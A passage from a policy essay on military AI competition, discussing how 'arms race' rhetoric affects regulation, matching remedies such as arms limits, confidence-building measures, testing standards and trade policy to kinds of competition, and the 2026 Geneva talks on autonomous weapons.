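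Commanders often push in the other direction, because they want weapons that work and demand sturdier equipment than civilian customers do. But AI is unusually hard to test. In 2019 RAND found that the Pentagon's testing methods were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

Competition probably adds to the danger. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that can improve their chances of winning by taking less care over safety, at the risk of a disaster that affects everyone. The risk is usually greater when a small lead makes victory much more likely. That condition fits superintelligence better than drones, where a small technical lead has seldom been decisive for long. But a state that wrongly believes a small lead will be decisive may also take less care over safety.

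### What the words "arms race" do

Several critics argue that calling the competition a race is itself harmful because it weakens regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples of people using the idea of a race to argue against regulation. In January 2025 President Trump cancelled his predecessor's safety requirements for AI companies as a threat to American technological leadership. OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state laws could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China.

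Abiri sees something similar in China, although the evidence there is more circumstantial. In 2023, while Chinese leaders were describing AI as a contest between major powers, regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance. But they kept security assessments and strict content controls.

These examples are good evidence that opponents of regulation find race language useful, but weaker evidence that the language changes what governments do. Companies would have opposed costly rules anyway. The ten-year ban never became law, despite the warnings about China. In his farewell address, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead in AI, but he also called for safeguards. Talk of a race has also helped to justify some regulation, notably export controls on chips. The clearest case of a race being used to lower standards is Hegseth's instruction to accept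 the risks of "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, because he was directing the armed forces rather than lobbying.

Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Britain's naval scare of 1909 offers some support, but the British were reacting to a specific false estimate, which is more likely than a general phrase to change a shipbuilding plan. Showing this for AI would require evidence of a Chinese decision that changed because American officials spoke of a race. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony, but his complaints included exclusive clubs and barriers to technology, and he did not announce a weapons programme.

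The opposite worry is that denying a race makes a country complacent. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer, wrote in 2020 that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China in AI it will fall behind everywhere. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) says that the United States gave up nuclear tests that produce an explosive yield and Russia did not. If so, a state can't count on a rival to match its restraint. But that doesn't show that avoiding the phrase "arms race" would make a state complacent.

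Wohlstetter's finding that American officials repeatedly underestimated Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s is better evidence of complacency. But McNamara was publicly describing an arms race at the time, so using the phrase "arms race" did not prevent the mistake. People who reject the phrase can also be impatient for progress, as Griffin and Scharre have shown.

Nobody has measured these effects well, but the risk from careless race language seems greater than the risk from avoiding it. Officials who want faster adoption can name the system they need and the rival capability it must beat, which conveys urgency without implying that testing is optional. Scharre advises governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" altogether, because other states may take them as a reason to cut corners.

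### Which remedies suit which category

A remedy that works for one category can be useless or harmful for another.

| Situation | Most suitable remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technological competition | Trade and industrial policy, alongside ordinary safety regulation | Trade restrictions invite retaliation |
| Military modernisation | Testing standards and rules on human control | Each state mostly checks itself |
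| Arms competition, or a build-up whose motive is unknown | Confidence-building measures | Openness can increase risk-taking |
| Arms race | Negotiated limits on the number or type of weapons | Each side must be able to check the other |

#### Limits on numbers

Arms limits suit an arms race because each side arms mainly in response to the other and so has a reason to stop if the other does. *Arms Control and Arms Race* gives two examples. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted fixed ratios between their battleship fleets and stopped building new battleships for ten years. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their ballistic missile launchers and limited their missile defences.

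These agreements covered large objects that were hard to hide. Inspectors could also tell the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed, even though they looked the same from outside. They did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. As Fujimoto and Benz explain, there is no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers can't yet examine a model's inner workings and reach a conclusion that all experts would accept. The technology may also change completely during a long negotiation.

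States could still limit some of the equipment that carries AI. If Russia and Ukraine reached a ceasefire, they might be able to cap long-range attack drones, which are relatively large and need launch sites. A cap on FPV drones would be almost impossible to check, because workshops can assemble them from civilian parts. Limiting numbers would also leave each side free to improve its software, as limits on launchers left the United States free to put several warheads on each missile. Limits can lapse even on weapons that inspectors can count. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

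#### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation, without requiring states to give up weapons. They might include notice of large drone exercises or a hotline for reporting that an autonomous system has malfunctioned. They suit cases where states are unsure of each other's motives. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control in AI, but not for confidence-building measures. These measures are most useful between insecure states, since a greedy state may exploit what it learns.

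Openness can also increase risk-taking. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, learning about a rival's capabilities gives states less reason to take risks if they turn out to be far apart, but more if they turn out to be close. It would therefore be safer for rivals to share how they test their systems than how well those systems perform. Scharre recommends openness about testing, and adds that spending on test facilities is a more convincing signal than a statement of principles.

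#### Testing standards

Testing standards suit modernisation because a state can adopt them without a partner. South Korea, for instance, could require its front-line sensors to pass a trial in snow and fog whatever North Korea does. A state in an arms race also benefits from weapons that work, so testing is the one remedy worthwhile in every category. It is hardest to apply in wartime, when waiting for a test result can also lead to deaths.

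#### Trade policy

The right tools for technological competition are the ones governments use for other industries, such as subsidies, export controls and product safety rules. Arbel and Tokson recommend investing in chips and electricity while regulating AI by weighing costs and benefits, as governments do with medicines and cars. Trade policy works poorly against an arms race in cheap drones because the computers that guide them are inexpensive and widely available.

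Mistaking technological competition for an arms race could be especially dangerous in frontier AI. Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposed deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. If a government mistook a company's commercial model for a military project, it could attack a data centre that was no threat to it.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

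The main international effort to control military AI concerns how weapons work rather than how many there are. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, agreed in Geneva to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. They left open whether the rules would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

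A common rule about human control suits modernisation better than an arms race. Many armed forces are acquiring autonomous weapons for their own reasons, and one rule could guide all of them. To limit an arms race, only the rivals need to agree. In 1922, three naval powers could settle their battleship ratios without a wider international agreement. In the Geneva talks, most supporters of binding rules were not the leading developers of the weapons, and the leading developers had a veto.

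Checking compliance would be difficult too. A drone that waits for an operator's permission to strike and one that does not may be identical except for a software setting. Rules could still require states to record who authorised each strike, or to test how a weapon behaves when it loses contact with its operator. Even states that did not trust each other would find such rules useful, because they would help commanders keep control of their own forces.

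At the slower end of Bendett's estimate, Russia and Ukraine would go through eight cycles of new drones and defences in the two years before the deadline. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Activists at the talks said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but were not yet widely used. Eleven days later, Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones.

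Some observers and former military officers want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. That would probably produce stronger rules sooner, but Russia and the United States could refuse to join. Such a treaty might influence how most countries modernise their armed forces but do little to restrain the states most likely to race.
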